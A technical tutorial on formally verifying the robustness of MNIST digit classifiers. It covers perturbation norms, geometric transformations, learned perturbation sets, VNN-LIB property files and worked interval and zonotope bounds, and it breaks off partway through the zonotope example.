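# Verifying the robustness of image classifiers over whole sets of inputs, with MNIST as the test case

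## The question a verifier answers, and why it is asked of MNIST

Robustness verification means trying to prove that a neural network gives the same label to every image in a stated set. Usually the set consists of all images that differ only slightly from one test image. For example, it might contain every version of a particular handwritten 7 in which no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. The subject lies between machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Researchers first tested most of its techniques on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits.

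The problem goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could fool a network with excellent test results. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered image from the original, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. Softmax regression, which has a single layer of weights, had the same weakness, so depth was not the cause. Theorists are still working on the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

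### The classifier and the property

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier is a function f that takes those 784 numbers and returns ten numbers called logits, one per digit. The predicted label is the digit with the highest logit.

Inside f, two kinds of step alternate. An affine step multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. A ReLU step then replaces every negative entry with zero. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write layer i as

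z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), with z_0 = x,

where σ is the ReLU. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so logits can be negative. Convolutions are affine steps as well, with many weights shared or set to zero. As long as no ReLU switches between its zero branch and its identity branch, the whole network is one affine function of the pixels. All the difficulty of verification comes from the switching.

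Now take a test image x with correct label y, and let S(x) be its perturbation set. With an L∞ ball of radius ε, S(x) holds every x' whose pixels each lie within ε of the corresponding pixel of x. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add the condition that each pixel stay between 0 and 1, because anything outside that range is not an image. (Rotations, blurs and other changes need differently shaped sets.) The network is locally robust at x, with the correct label, if

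f_y(x') − f_k(x') > 0 for every x' in S(x) and every rival class k ≠ y.

The difference on the left is the margin of y over k. There are nine rivals, so nine margins, and for each of them only the lowest value over the set matters:

m_k = min over x' in S(x) of [f_y(x') − f_k(x')].

If all nine minima are positive, no image in S(x) gets another label. If some m_k is negative, the image at which the minimum occurs is a counterexample. A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, which the strict inequality counts as a failure. A large margin at x does not prove that the label stays the same throughout S(x). Suppose the logits at x are 9 for the digit 7 and 6 for the digit 1, a margin of 3. Some combination of small pixel changes may lower the logit for 7 by 2 and raise the logit for 1 by 2, which changes the label.

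The margin is convenient to work with because the final layer is affine. Subtracting row k of its weight matrix from row y, and doing the same with the constants, gives a network whose single output is the margin. A verifier can therefore minimise the margin separately for each rival label. *DeepSafe* (2017) did this on MNIST with Reluplex, an early complete verifier, running one search per rival. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead combine the nine margins by taking the smallest, which they call the worst-case logit difference, and accept the proof once a lower bound on it is above zero.

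*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states the property differently, requiring that no output move by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in the set. If every logit moves by at most δ, each margin falls by at most 2δ, so the label cannot change when δ is less than half the smallest margin at x. But an unchanged label does not imply that the outputs stayed within δ, because all ten logits can rise by the same large amount without affecting the label.

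A smaller ambiguity concerns the label y. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban take it to be the label the network predicted for x, whereas Tjeng and colleagues take it to be the true label. The two definitions differ only when the network misclassifies x. If the network then gives the same wrong label to every input in the set, it satisfies the first definition and violates the second.

### Why testing cannot settle it

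Testing every image in S(x) one at a time, the obvious alternative to proof, would take too long. MNIST stores each pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart. A radius of 0.1 spans 25.5 of those steps, so a pixel can move by up to 25 levels in either direction. Every pixel has at least 26 allowed values, because even a fully black or fully white one can keep its value or move up to 25 levels in one direction. The set around a single digit therefore holds at least 26^784 images, or about 10^1109. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 10^1100 seconds.

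Checking only the corners of the box, where every pixel has moved as far as it can, does not help much. If f were affine, each margin would reach its minimum at a corner, and the signs of the weights would determine which one. With ReLUs, the minimum can lie elsewhere, and the box has up to 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236.

Even a large random sample can miss the harmful images. Szegedy and colleagues tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel fooled it on every image they tried, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, fooled it on none. To see how this can happen, suppose the score is linear and all 784 weights have the same magnitude w. An adversary who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 784εw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only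 about √784 εw = 28εw. Real networks are not linear, but there too the harmful images can make up such a tiny part of the set that random sampling practically never finds one.

An attack searches more intelligently, typically by following the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels to find a change that flips the label. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, since anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the wrong label, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares several attacks on the same ordinarily trained MNIST network. At L∞ radius 0.03, they all leave between 91.9% and 93.2% of images correctly classified. At radius 0.11, the weakest attack leaves 34.4% and the strongest 2.4%, so someone who ran only the weakest would overestimate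 the network's robustness more than tenfold.

Even the strongest available attack cannot show that no counterexample exists. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the nearest counterexample exactly and compared it with the one found by a leading attack. Under L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum distance on average. In many individual cases, however, the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. At a radius between the two distances, the attack would have made the image look safe when it was not. People designing defences had already run into the same weakness. By Carlini and colleagues' count, later attacks had broken more than half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

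### Three verdicts

A verifier analyzes S(x) as a whole and treats pixels as real numbers, so a proof covers the 8-bit images and everything between them. It returns one of three results. "Proved" means that all nine margins are positive over the entire set. "Refuted" means that the verifier found a counterexample. "Undecided" means that it did neither, because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. Liu and colleagues call these results "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use 1, −1 and 0.

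A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Tjeng and colleagues explain the difference using the set of all outputs that the network can produce from S(x). An incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains the real one. If every point in the larger set gives the right label, so does every point in the real set, and the property is proved. If some point in the larger set gives a wrong label, that point may not be the output for any image in S(x), so the verifier should answer "undecided". Liu and colleagues point out that some solvers report "violated" in this case, which can be wrong when they have no counterexample.

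Complete verifiers analyze the exact set of outputs, which makes them slow. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the worst-case running time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice everyone sets a time limit, so complete verifiers leave some cases undecided, as incomplete ones do. With a longer limit, however, a complete verifier can decide more cases.

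In the annual competition for these tools, the time limit is part of the question. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a timeout, and their example is an MNIST classifier with one image and one value of ε. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The size of that penalty seems right. A verifier that is occasionally unsound is worse than a slow one, because its false proofs look the same as correct ones.

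Researchers repeat the question over a test set and report clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. It depends on the verifier as well as the network, because an image the verifier can't decide is counted as uncertified whether or not a counterexample exists.

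When the verifier decides every image, the certified accuracy equals the true robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to achieve this for an MNIST classifier at L∞ radius 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the other 95.62% robust. With harder networks, some images remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues list a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, despite being allowed 1,000 seconds for each, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

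### Why MNIST

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, written by US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students. Its makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 × 28 frame, which leaves much of every image black. Grey appears mainly at the edges of the strokes, which the scaling smoothed. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that rounding every pixel to black or white barely affects a classifier's accuracy.

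Early verification work adopted MNIST because few other datasets were small enough. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit for verification at networks of a few hundred neurons. That was enough for a respectable MNIST classifier. Theirs had three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and it reached 97% accuracy. MNIST images are also small, with 784 numbers each, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 150,528 for the ImageNet pictures in one of the competition's benchmarks. With fewer inputs, the image can change in fewer directions, and the verifier has a smaller first layer to analyse.

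MNIST is small, but verifying its classifiers was hard at first. For each of ten test images, Carlini and colleagues searched for the nearest counterexample with each of the nine other labels, 90 searches in all. Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of them on the ordinarily trained network. *DeepSafe* allowed 12 hours for each region of images that it checked. Verifiers then improved quickly. Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.52 seconds per image to decide whether a convolutional MNIST classifier was robust at radius 0.1, with no timeouts, and their method could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

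By then researchers were using MNIST by habit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes robustness on MNIST as a standard benchmark, though it disputes the common view that the benchmark was close to solved. Much of the competition now uses larger images, but the 2026 edition still included MNIST classifiers in several benchmarks. That same year, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* tested its method on 344 robustness queries, all on MNIST networks.

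## Choosing the set of perturbed images

A proof of local robustness covers only the images in S(x), so S(x) must be defined before verification starts. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes it informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to x. Most work on MNIST instead defines S(x) as the images within a distance ε of x, so the result depends on the choice of distance as well as on ε.

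### Four norms

Write δ for the list of 784 pixel changes, x' − x. The four common sets limit δ in different ways.

| Set | Condition | Largest change to one pixel, if the rest stay fixed | Largest change to all 784 pixels at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest \|δ_i\| ≤ ε | ε | ε each |
| L2 | √(Σ δ_i²) ≤ ε | ε | ε/28 each |
| L1 | Σ \|δ_i\| ≤ ε | ε | ε/784 each |
| L0 | at most k of the δ_i are nonzero | anything from black to white | impossible unless k = 784 |

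On a digit, an L∞ change looks like grain over the whole image. At radius 0.1, a black background pixel can become very dark grey, and at 0.3, the background can turn blotchy while the strokes fade to 0.7. An L2 change can be a faint haze everywhere or a few strong specks. L1 tilts further towards specks. At L1 radius 3, an adversary can turn three black pixels white, but the same total change spread evenly moves each pixel by about one grey level out of 255, too little to see. An L0 change sets a few pixels to arbitrary values and leaves the rest untouched.

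The L0 set is hard for a verifier to handle because it isn't convex. With k = 3 it is a union of about 80 million boxes, one for each choice of three pixels. The verifier has to check the boxes separately or enclose them all in a larger convex set.

The same number means very different things in different norms. In an L∞ ball of radius 0.3, the farthest images are the corners, where every pixel has moved by 0.3. Their L2 distance from x is

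√(784 × 0.3²) = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

An L2 ball of radius 0.3 lies entirely inside that L∞ ball, and a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by only 0.011, less than three grey levels. An L2 ball would need a radius of 8.4 to cover the whole L∞ ball. It would then also contain images in which 70 pixels have flipped between black and white, since 8.4² is about 70. A 1 drawn as a vertical bar 20 pixels tall and 3 wide has only 60 pixels, so an adversary could erase it without leaving the larger L2 ball.

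A certificate for one norm can be converted to the other, sometimes with a smaller radius. A proof for L∞ radius ε also holds for L2 radius ε, but a proof for L2 radius ε only gives L∞ radius ε/28, so an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L∞ radius of 0.036.

### The customary radii

Most work on MNIST uses an L∞ radius of 0.1 or 0.3, which is 25.5 or 76.5 grey levels. The 0.3 radius spread after Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained and attacked MNIST networks with it in 2017. The first papers on certified training, from late 2017 and early 2018, used 0.1, when most provable methods could not yet handle 0.3. Both radii have remained in use. Wong and Kolter used 0.3 for their MNIST noise experiments in 2020, and the example command in the documentation of Vehicle, a specification tool described below, sets epsilon to 0.1. These conventions are useful for comparing methods, but neither is based on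 a measurement of what human readers tolerate.

The radii used for MNIST are also much larger than those used for other datasets. A radius of 0.3 is about 38 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255. Such large radii are possible on MNIST because so few of its pixels are grey. If a pixel starts at 0 or 1 and moves by at most 0.3, rounding it to the nearer extreme restores it exactly. The limit is 0.5, because at that radius the set around every digit contains the same uniform mid-grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust on both a 3 and an 8.

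### Changes that norms describe badly

Shifting a white vertical bar, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, sideways by one pixel turns one column of 20 pixels from white to black and another from black to white. A reader would hardly notice, but the L∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. An L∞ ball around the original image that is large enough to include the shifted one therefore includes every possible image.

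An L∞ certificate doesn't show that a network can handle badly centred digits, and training against L∞ noise doesn't help much with such shifts either. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) tried 100 random translations of up to two pixels on each of a set of MNIST test images. They found a translation that fooled an ordinary network on 52.0% of the images, a network trained against L∞ attacks on 45.5%, and a network trained on shifted digits on 4.0%.

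Some of these changes are still easy to write down. In a patch attack, the adversary controls only a small square of the image. For a 5 × 5 square in a known position, S(x) is a box in which 25 pixels range over [0, 1] and the other 759 stay fixed. There are 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so a complete check takes 576 queries, each with only 25 free inputs. An L0 set with k = 25 would contain all of these images, but it would also allow about 10^47 other choices of pixels. Occlusion by a square of the same size and one fixed colour is even easier to check if the square is aligned with the pixel grid, because there are only 576 possible images and one can run the classifier on each.

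Brightness and contrast change every pixel by the same rule, p' = αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Since p is known, p' is linear in α and β, and a verifier can represent the set of changed images exactly, except for clipping. This set is tiny compared with the L∞ ball around it. With α = 1, raising β from 0 to 0.2 adds the same amount to every pixel, while the L∞ ball of radius 0.2 allows each of the 784 pixels to change independently by up to 0.2. A proof over the ball also covers these brightness changes, but the ball may contain a counterexample that no brightness change could produce.

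Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation are harder to handle. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) also separates these geometric changes from patches and L∞ changes, because only patches and L∞ changes have a closed formula for the input region that a verifier can use directly.

### How a rotation acts on one pixel

To rotate a digit, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where each one came from in the old image. With coordinates measured from the centre, the new pixel at (i, j) comes from the point

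(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).

This point rarely falls on a pixel centre, so the program interpolates. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with weights that decrease linearly with horizontal and vertical distance.

Balunović and colleagues work through this calculation for one pixel of an MNIST digit. They place pixel centres at odd coordinates, two units apart, and rotate the image by −45°. The new pixel at (5, 1) takes its value from the point (2.83, 4.24) in the original image, which lies between the pixels at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). These four pixels have weights of about 3%, 35%, 5% and 57%, which give a new value of about 0.30.

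As the angle varies, the source point moves along an arc, and each time it enters a new cell, a different set of four pixels determines the value. Within a cell, the value is a quadratic function of the point's coordinates, which depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. The exact set of rotated images is therefore a one-parameter curve in 784-dimensional space, which verifiers built for boxes and linear constraints can't use directly.

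The simplest remedy is interval arithmetic, which the 2019 paper on the verifier DeepPoly applied to rotations. It replaces each quantity with its smallest and largest possible values and carries those ranges through the formula. For the pixel at (5, 1) and angles from −45° to 0°, the cosine lies between 0.71 and 1, and the sine between −0.71 and 0. The source point then ranges from 2.83 to 5 horizontally and from 0.71 to 4.54 vertically. That rectangle contains (5, 4.5), which is 6.7 units from the centre, but rotation preserves distance, so the real source points are all 5.1 units from the centre. The rectangle includes impossible points because the method lets the two coordinates vary independently, although one angle determines both. The method then takes the darkest and lightest values over the whole rectangle, and does the same for each of the 784 pixels as if every pixel had its own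 angle.

### DeepG: a sloping line above and below each pixel

Balunović and colleagues' system, DeepG, keeps the angle in the description. For each pixel it looks for two straight lines, one below and one above the pixel's true value at every angle in the range:

a·θ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ c·θ + d.

Finding the lower line takes three steps, which the same pixel illustrates for angles from 0 to π/4 radians.

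1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG computes the pixel value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays at or below all five samples with the smallest average gap. The answer is 1.07 − 0.90θ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. Between the samples, the true curve might still dip below it.
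2. **Bound the worst violation.** DeepG computes a limit L on how fast the gap between line and curve can change with the angle. If it knows the gap at the midpoint of an interval of width w, the gap elsewhere in that interval can differ by at most Lw/2. It keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. Here the violation comes to 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
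3. **Shift the line.** Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.90θ, which is below the true pixel value at every angle in the range.

The upper line comes from the same procedure with the directions reversed. Translation has two parameters, so the lines become planes, but nothing else changes. DeepG then passes all 784 pairs of bounds to DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds through the network.

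Every pair of lines depends on the same θ, so the verification still accounts for how the pixel values change together. The bounds leave some slack because they also include images that no rotation produces, in which one pixel is on its lower line and its neighbour is on its upper line. Splitting the range of angles into shorter intervals and verifying each one separately reduces this slack, because a curve is nearly straight over a short interval.

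On MNIST, DeepG certified far more images than intervals did. Balunović and colleagues took 100 random test images, discarded the misclassified ones and gave both methods the same pieces and roughly the same running time. For rotations of up to 30° either way, intervals certified 7.1% of the images and DeepG 87.8%. For translations of up to two pixels in both directions, the figures were 0.0% and 77.0%. Compound changes remained difficult. DeepG certified 34.0% of the images when scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5°, contrast changes of up to 5% and brightness changes of up to 0.01 could all happen together. Testing 100 random samples per image found no failures, but these two results don't establish how many of the uncertified images were robust.

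Balunović and colleagues tested whether sloping bounds alone explain DeepG's success by building linear bounds for the individual additions and multiplications inside each transformation. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, those bounds certified 14% of images, compared with 0% for intervals and 90% for DeepG. So most of the gain came from treating the transformation as one function, which avoids losing precision at every step.

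### Faster geometric bounds, and Super-DeepG

DeepG was slow, and later work aimed for either speed or precision. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) went back to intervals, ran them on a graphics processor over very short pieces, and trained networks to suit them. Its verifier, FGV, certified 94.2% of MNIST images for 30° rotations in under a thousandth of a second each. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) aimed for precision by bounding each pixel with lines made of several straight segments.

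Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept DeepG's straight lines and rewrote the computation for graphics processors. Their system, Super-DeepG, needs no linear program. They prove that the best line must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG calculates the best slope through each sample directly and keeps the best line overall. It also replaces the repeated splitting in step 2 with a fixed grid of equal intervals, which the processor evaluates all at once.

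The MNIST comparison used the first 100 test images and a convolutional network trained against attacks. In the table, "proved" is the number of these images proved robust, and the times are per image.

| Change | Size of each piece | Correct before any change | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° | 6° | 98 | 86 proved, 48.38 s | 86 proved, 1.14 s |
| Rotation, ±30° | 1° | 98 | 98 proved, 210.72 s | 98 proved, 0.40 s |
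| Scaling, ±2% | whole range | 100 | 98 proved, 4.25 s | 99 proved, 0.16 s |
| Shearing, ±2% | whole range | 100 | 98 proved, 4.30 s | 100 proved, 0.16 s |
| Translation, ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixel | 99 | 98 proved, 460.93 s | 98 proved, 1.34 s |

In the two rotation rows, both systems leave 12 correctly classified images unproved with 6° pieces and prove all 12 with 1° pieces. The network is the same in both rows, so the 12 failures came from loose bounds. Super-DeepG's 1° run was faster because its 6° run used 1,000 samples and a much finer grid. With 10 samples, the 6° run took 0.13 seconds and proved the same 86 images. The 86 here and the 87.8% from 2019 are the same success rate, because the 2019 figure divides by the 98 images that the network classified correctly instead of all 100.

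Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster than DeepG, but this ratio doesn't measure the new mathematics alone, because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. The purpose of the redesign was to make it possible to use the card.

Super-DeepG's advantage over the other methods depends on the network. Cohen and colleagues quote a published 91% for the piecewise-linear method with 6° pieces, which is better than their own 86% with Super-DeepG, but the piecewise-linear method took 28.3 seconds per image. On the network trained for FGV, Super-DeepG certified 94.3% and FGV 94.2%, and FGV was about 85 times faster. On the network without that training, FGV stopped improving at 70%, even with pieces as small as 0.00025°, while Super-DeepG reached 98%.

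For MNIST, verifying robustness to rotation alone is now close to solved at ranges a reader would accept. However, the certificate depends on the interpolation rule. It covers the stored digit after a program has rotated it using bilinear interpolation, which differs slightly from the image a scanner would produce if someone turned the paper.

### Sets that a generative model produces

Nobody has a formula for a change of pen, or for snow on a road sign. Wong and Kolter's answer is to learn the set from examples. They collect pairs, each consisting of an image and an altered version of it, and train a generator g that takes the original x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set is then

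S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This is again an ordinary ball, but in the space of latent vectors z, where a small change might tilt the digit slightly. The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress the difference between an original image and its altered version into z, and to rebuild the altered image from z.

A learned set can be wrong, so Wong and Kolter ask whether it contains a close match for each real altered image, including ones held back from training. They call this the necessary subset property and prove that training the autoencoder well enough guarantees it approximately. They choose ε as the smallest radius that covers the encodings of all the alterations in a validation set, because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small.

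Wong and Kolter used MNIST to check their method on sets whose exact definitions they already knew. For digits rotated by up to 45°, rescaled by up to 30% and placed at random in a larger frame, the closest match in the learned set had an error of 0.11, and training required only one altered copy of each digit. For L∞ noise of radius 0.3, the error was 0.25 to 0.27, even with 784 latent numbers. That makes sense, since independent noise in every pixel has no simpler description for a model to learn. Wong and Kolter say that an exact definition, when one exists, is always better than a learned one.

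*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) makes learned sets usable in verification by connecting the generator's output to the classifier's input and treating the pair as one network. The original image stays fixed, the latent vector ranges over a ball of radius δ, and the verifier must prove that the label never changes. One obstacle is that image generators usually end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that squeeze each pixel into the range 0 to 1. An MNIST generator has 784 of them, and many verifiers supported only ReLUs.

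Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each kind of change and tested an ordinarily trained classifier on 100 digits it classified correctly. The counts below are how many of those digits were proved robust.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
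| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Results in the table can be compared along a row, but not directly between rows. The generator rescales δ for each image, and each generator has its own latent space, so 0.2 for shear and 0.2 for brightness have no common unit. The table therefore doesn't show that the classifier copes far better with brightness than with shear. Comparing the two would require converting δ back into degrees or grey levels.

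The more basic limitation, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the proof depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator never learned to produce a strongly slanted 7, the proof doesn't cover one. When verification fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier misclassified a reasonable digit or the generator produced a bad one.

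The "distribution shift" benchmark in the verification competition comes from this work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a generator of sheared digits joined to an MNIST classifier. The combined network has 792 inputs, 784 for the image and 8 for the latent vector. Three of the tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, settled all 72 instances, proving 65 and refuting 7. At this size, verification is no longer the hard part, and the remaining doubt is whether the generator produces the right sheared digits.

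### Writing the property down for a tool

Competition tools read two files. The first holds the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. The second holds the property in VNN-LIB, a text format that names the inputs X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs Y_0, Y_1 and so on. For a 7 at L∞ radius 0.1, the main lines look like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)        ; one line per pixel, to X_783
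(declare-const Y_0 Real)        ; one line per logit, to Y_9

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))           ; a black pixel: 0 to 0.1
(assert (<= X_0 0.1))
(assert (>= X_300 0.45))        ; a grey pixel of value 0.55
(assert (<= X_300 0.65))
(assert (>= X_301 0.9))         ; a white pixel: 0.9 to 1
(assert (<= X_301 1.0))

(assert (or (and (>= Y_0 Y_7))
            (and (>= Y_1 Y_7))
            ...                 ; every digit except 7
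            (and (>= Y_9 Y_7))))
```

The file describes a counterexample to robustness, which is an image in the box on which some rival digit ties with or beats 7. "Unsat" means that no such image exists and the network is robust, while "sat" means that the tool found one. With `and` in place of `or`, the file would describe an image on which all nine rivals tie with or beat 7 at once. Such images are much rarer, so the tool could correctly return "unsat" for a network that is easy to fool.

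A rotation is harder to write in VNN-LIB than a box, so the usual solution is to move the complicated part into the network. The property file then only has to give ranges for a few numbers. The distribution-shift benchmark does this with its generator, and Super-DeepG does it with an extra first layer whose input is the angle. Kaulen and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose designers put sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB could not express them. Version 2.0 of the format has since given the query language a precise syntax and meaning, and its release announcement offers parsers for C++, Python, Julia and Agda.

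Few people write 784 pairs of bounds by hand. In Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the user states the robustness property once and supplies the network, images, labels and epsilon on the command line. Vehicle then generates the queries and sends them to a verifier. A few mistakes are easy to make whether a person or a program produces the query file, and some are much worse than others.

Failing to clip pixel values to [0, 1] is the mildest mistake. The range for a black pixel then runs from −0.1 to 0.1, twice as wide as it should be, and the range for a white pixel is also doubled. A proof over this larger set is still valid for the real images inside it. But the tool may fail to find a proof, or may return a counterexample with negative brightness, which makes the network look less robust than it is.

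Mixing units can make the set smaller than intended. Many MNIST networks expect normalised pixels, with the dataset's mean, 0.1307, subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation, 0.3081. In those units a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.1/0.3081, or about 0.325. Someone who writes 0.1 in the file has tested an original radius of only 0.031, about 8 grey levels instead of 25, and will report a radius more than three times the one they verified. The clipping limits also change, to −0.424 for black and 2.82 for white. Clipping normalised values to [0, 1] would remove black from the set, so a proof over the remaining images would not cover the original digit.

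The inputs can also be in the wrong order. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* has users state whether a network takes a flat list of features or an image with separate spatial dimensions. If the property file lists pixels row by row and the network reads them column by column, the tool will analyse a digit reflected across its diagonal.

Two habits prevent most of these errors. The first is to build the normalisation into the ONNX network as its first layer, so that the property file can use plain pixel values. The second is to undo the effect of clipping on the ranges, run the centre of the box through the network, and check that the logits match those for the original image before verifying anything.

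## Bounding the outputs over the whole set

Once the property is in a file, the remaining step is to compute a lower bound on the smallest margin over S(x). Incomplete verifiers compute this bound in different ways, so they differ in how many true properties they leave undecided.

A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to compare the main methods by hand. Both pixels, x1 and x2, have the value 0.5, and the L∞ radius is 0.2, so each pixel ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The network computes

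z = x1 − x2, P = ReLU(z + 0.2), Q = ReLU(z),

and its margin is

m = 0.05 + P − Q.

ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so P is never below Q and m is never below 0.05. The property is therefore true. When z is −0.2 or less, P and Q are both zero and m equals 0.05. A verifier has to prove the property with a procedure that also works on thousands of neurons, and most of the standard procedures fail on this example.

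### Intervals

Interval bound propagation carries ranges through the network layer by layer, as interval arithmetic did through the rotation formula. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r. After an affine step y = Wx + b,

midpoint of y = Wc + b, half-width of y = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The signs drop out because a range of ±0.2 is still ±0.2 after multiplication by −1. A ReLU step acts on the two ends of the range, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

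In the example, W is (1, −1) and both half-widths are 0.2, so z has midpoint 0 and half-width 0.4. That puts z in [−0.4, 0.4] and z + 0.2 in [−0.2, 0.6]. Both neurons are unstable. P then lies in [0, 0.6] and Q in [0, 0.4], and the margin is lowest when P is as small and Q as large as possible:

m ≥ 0.05 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.35.

No pair of pixels comes close to this value. P is zero only if z is at most −0.2, and Q is 0.4 only if z is 0.4.

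The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the midpoints and once for the half-widths. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. Its bounds are usually too loose to be useful on an ordinary network, but *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can be trained to make the bounds tight.

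### Zonotopes

Intervals lose the fact that P and Q depend on the same pixels. A zonotope keeps part of it by writing every quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The pixels become

x1 = 0.5 + 0.2e1, x2 = 0.5 + 0.2e2,

so z = 0.2e1 − 0.2e2 and z + 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.2e1 − 0.2e2. Affine steps cause no error at all, because adding and scaling such expressions gives another expression of the same kind.

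ReLUs that cannot switch cause no error either. For an unstable one with input range [l, u], the usual choice is to enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line lies −λl above it. A new unknown records where in the band the output falls. For P, the slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the band is 0.15 high. For Q, the slope is 0.5 and the band is 0.2 high. This gives

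P = 0.75(z + 0.2) + 0.075 + 0.075e3,
Q = 0.5z + 0.1 + 0.1e4.

Subtracting Q from P cancels most of the dependence on z:

m = 0.175 + 0.05e1 − 0.05e2 + 0.075e3 − 0.1e4.

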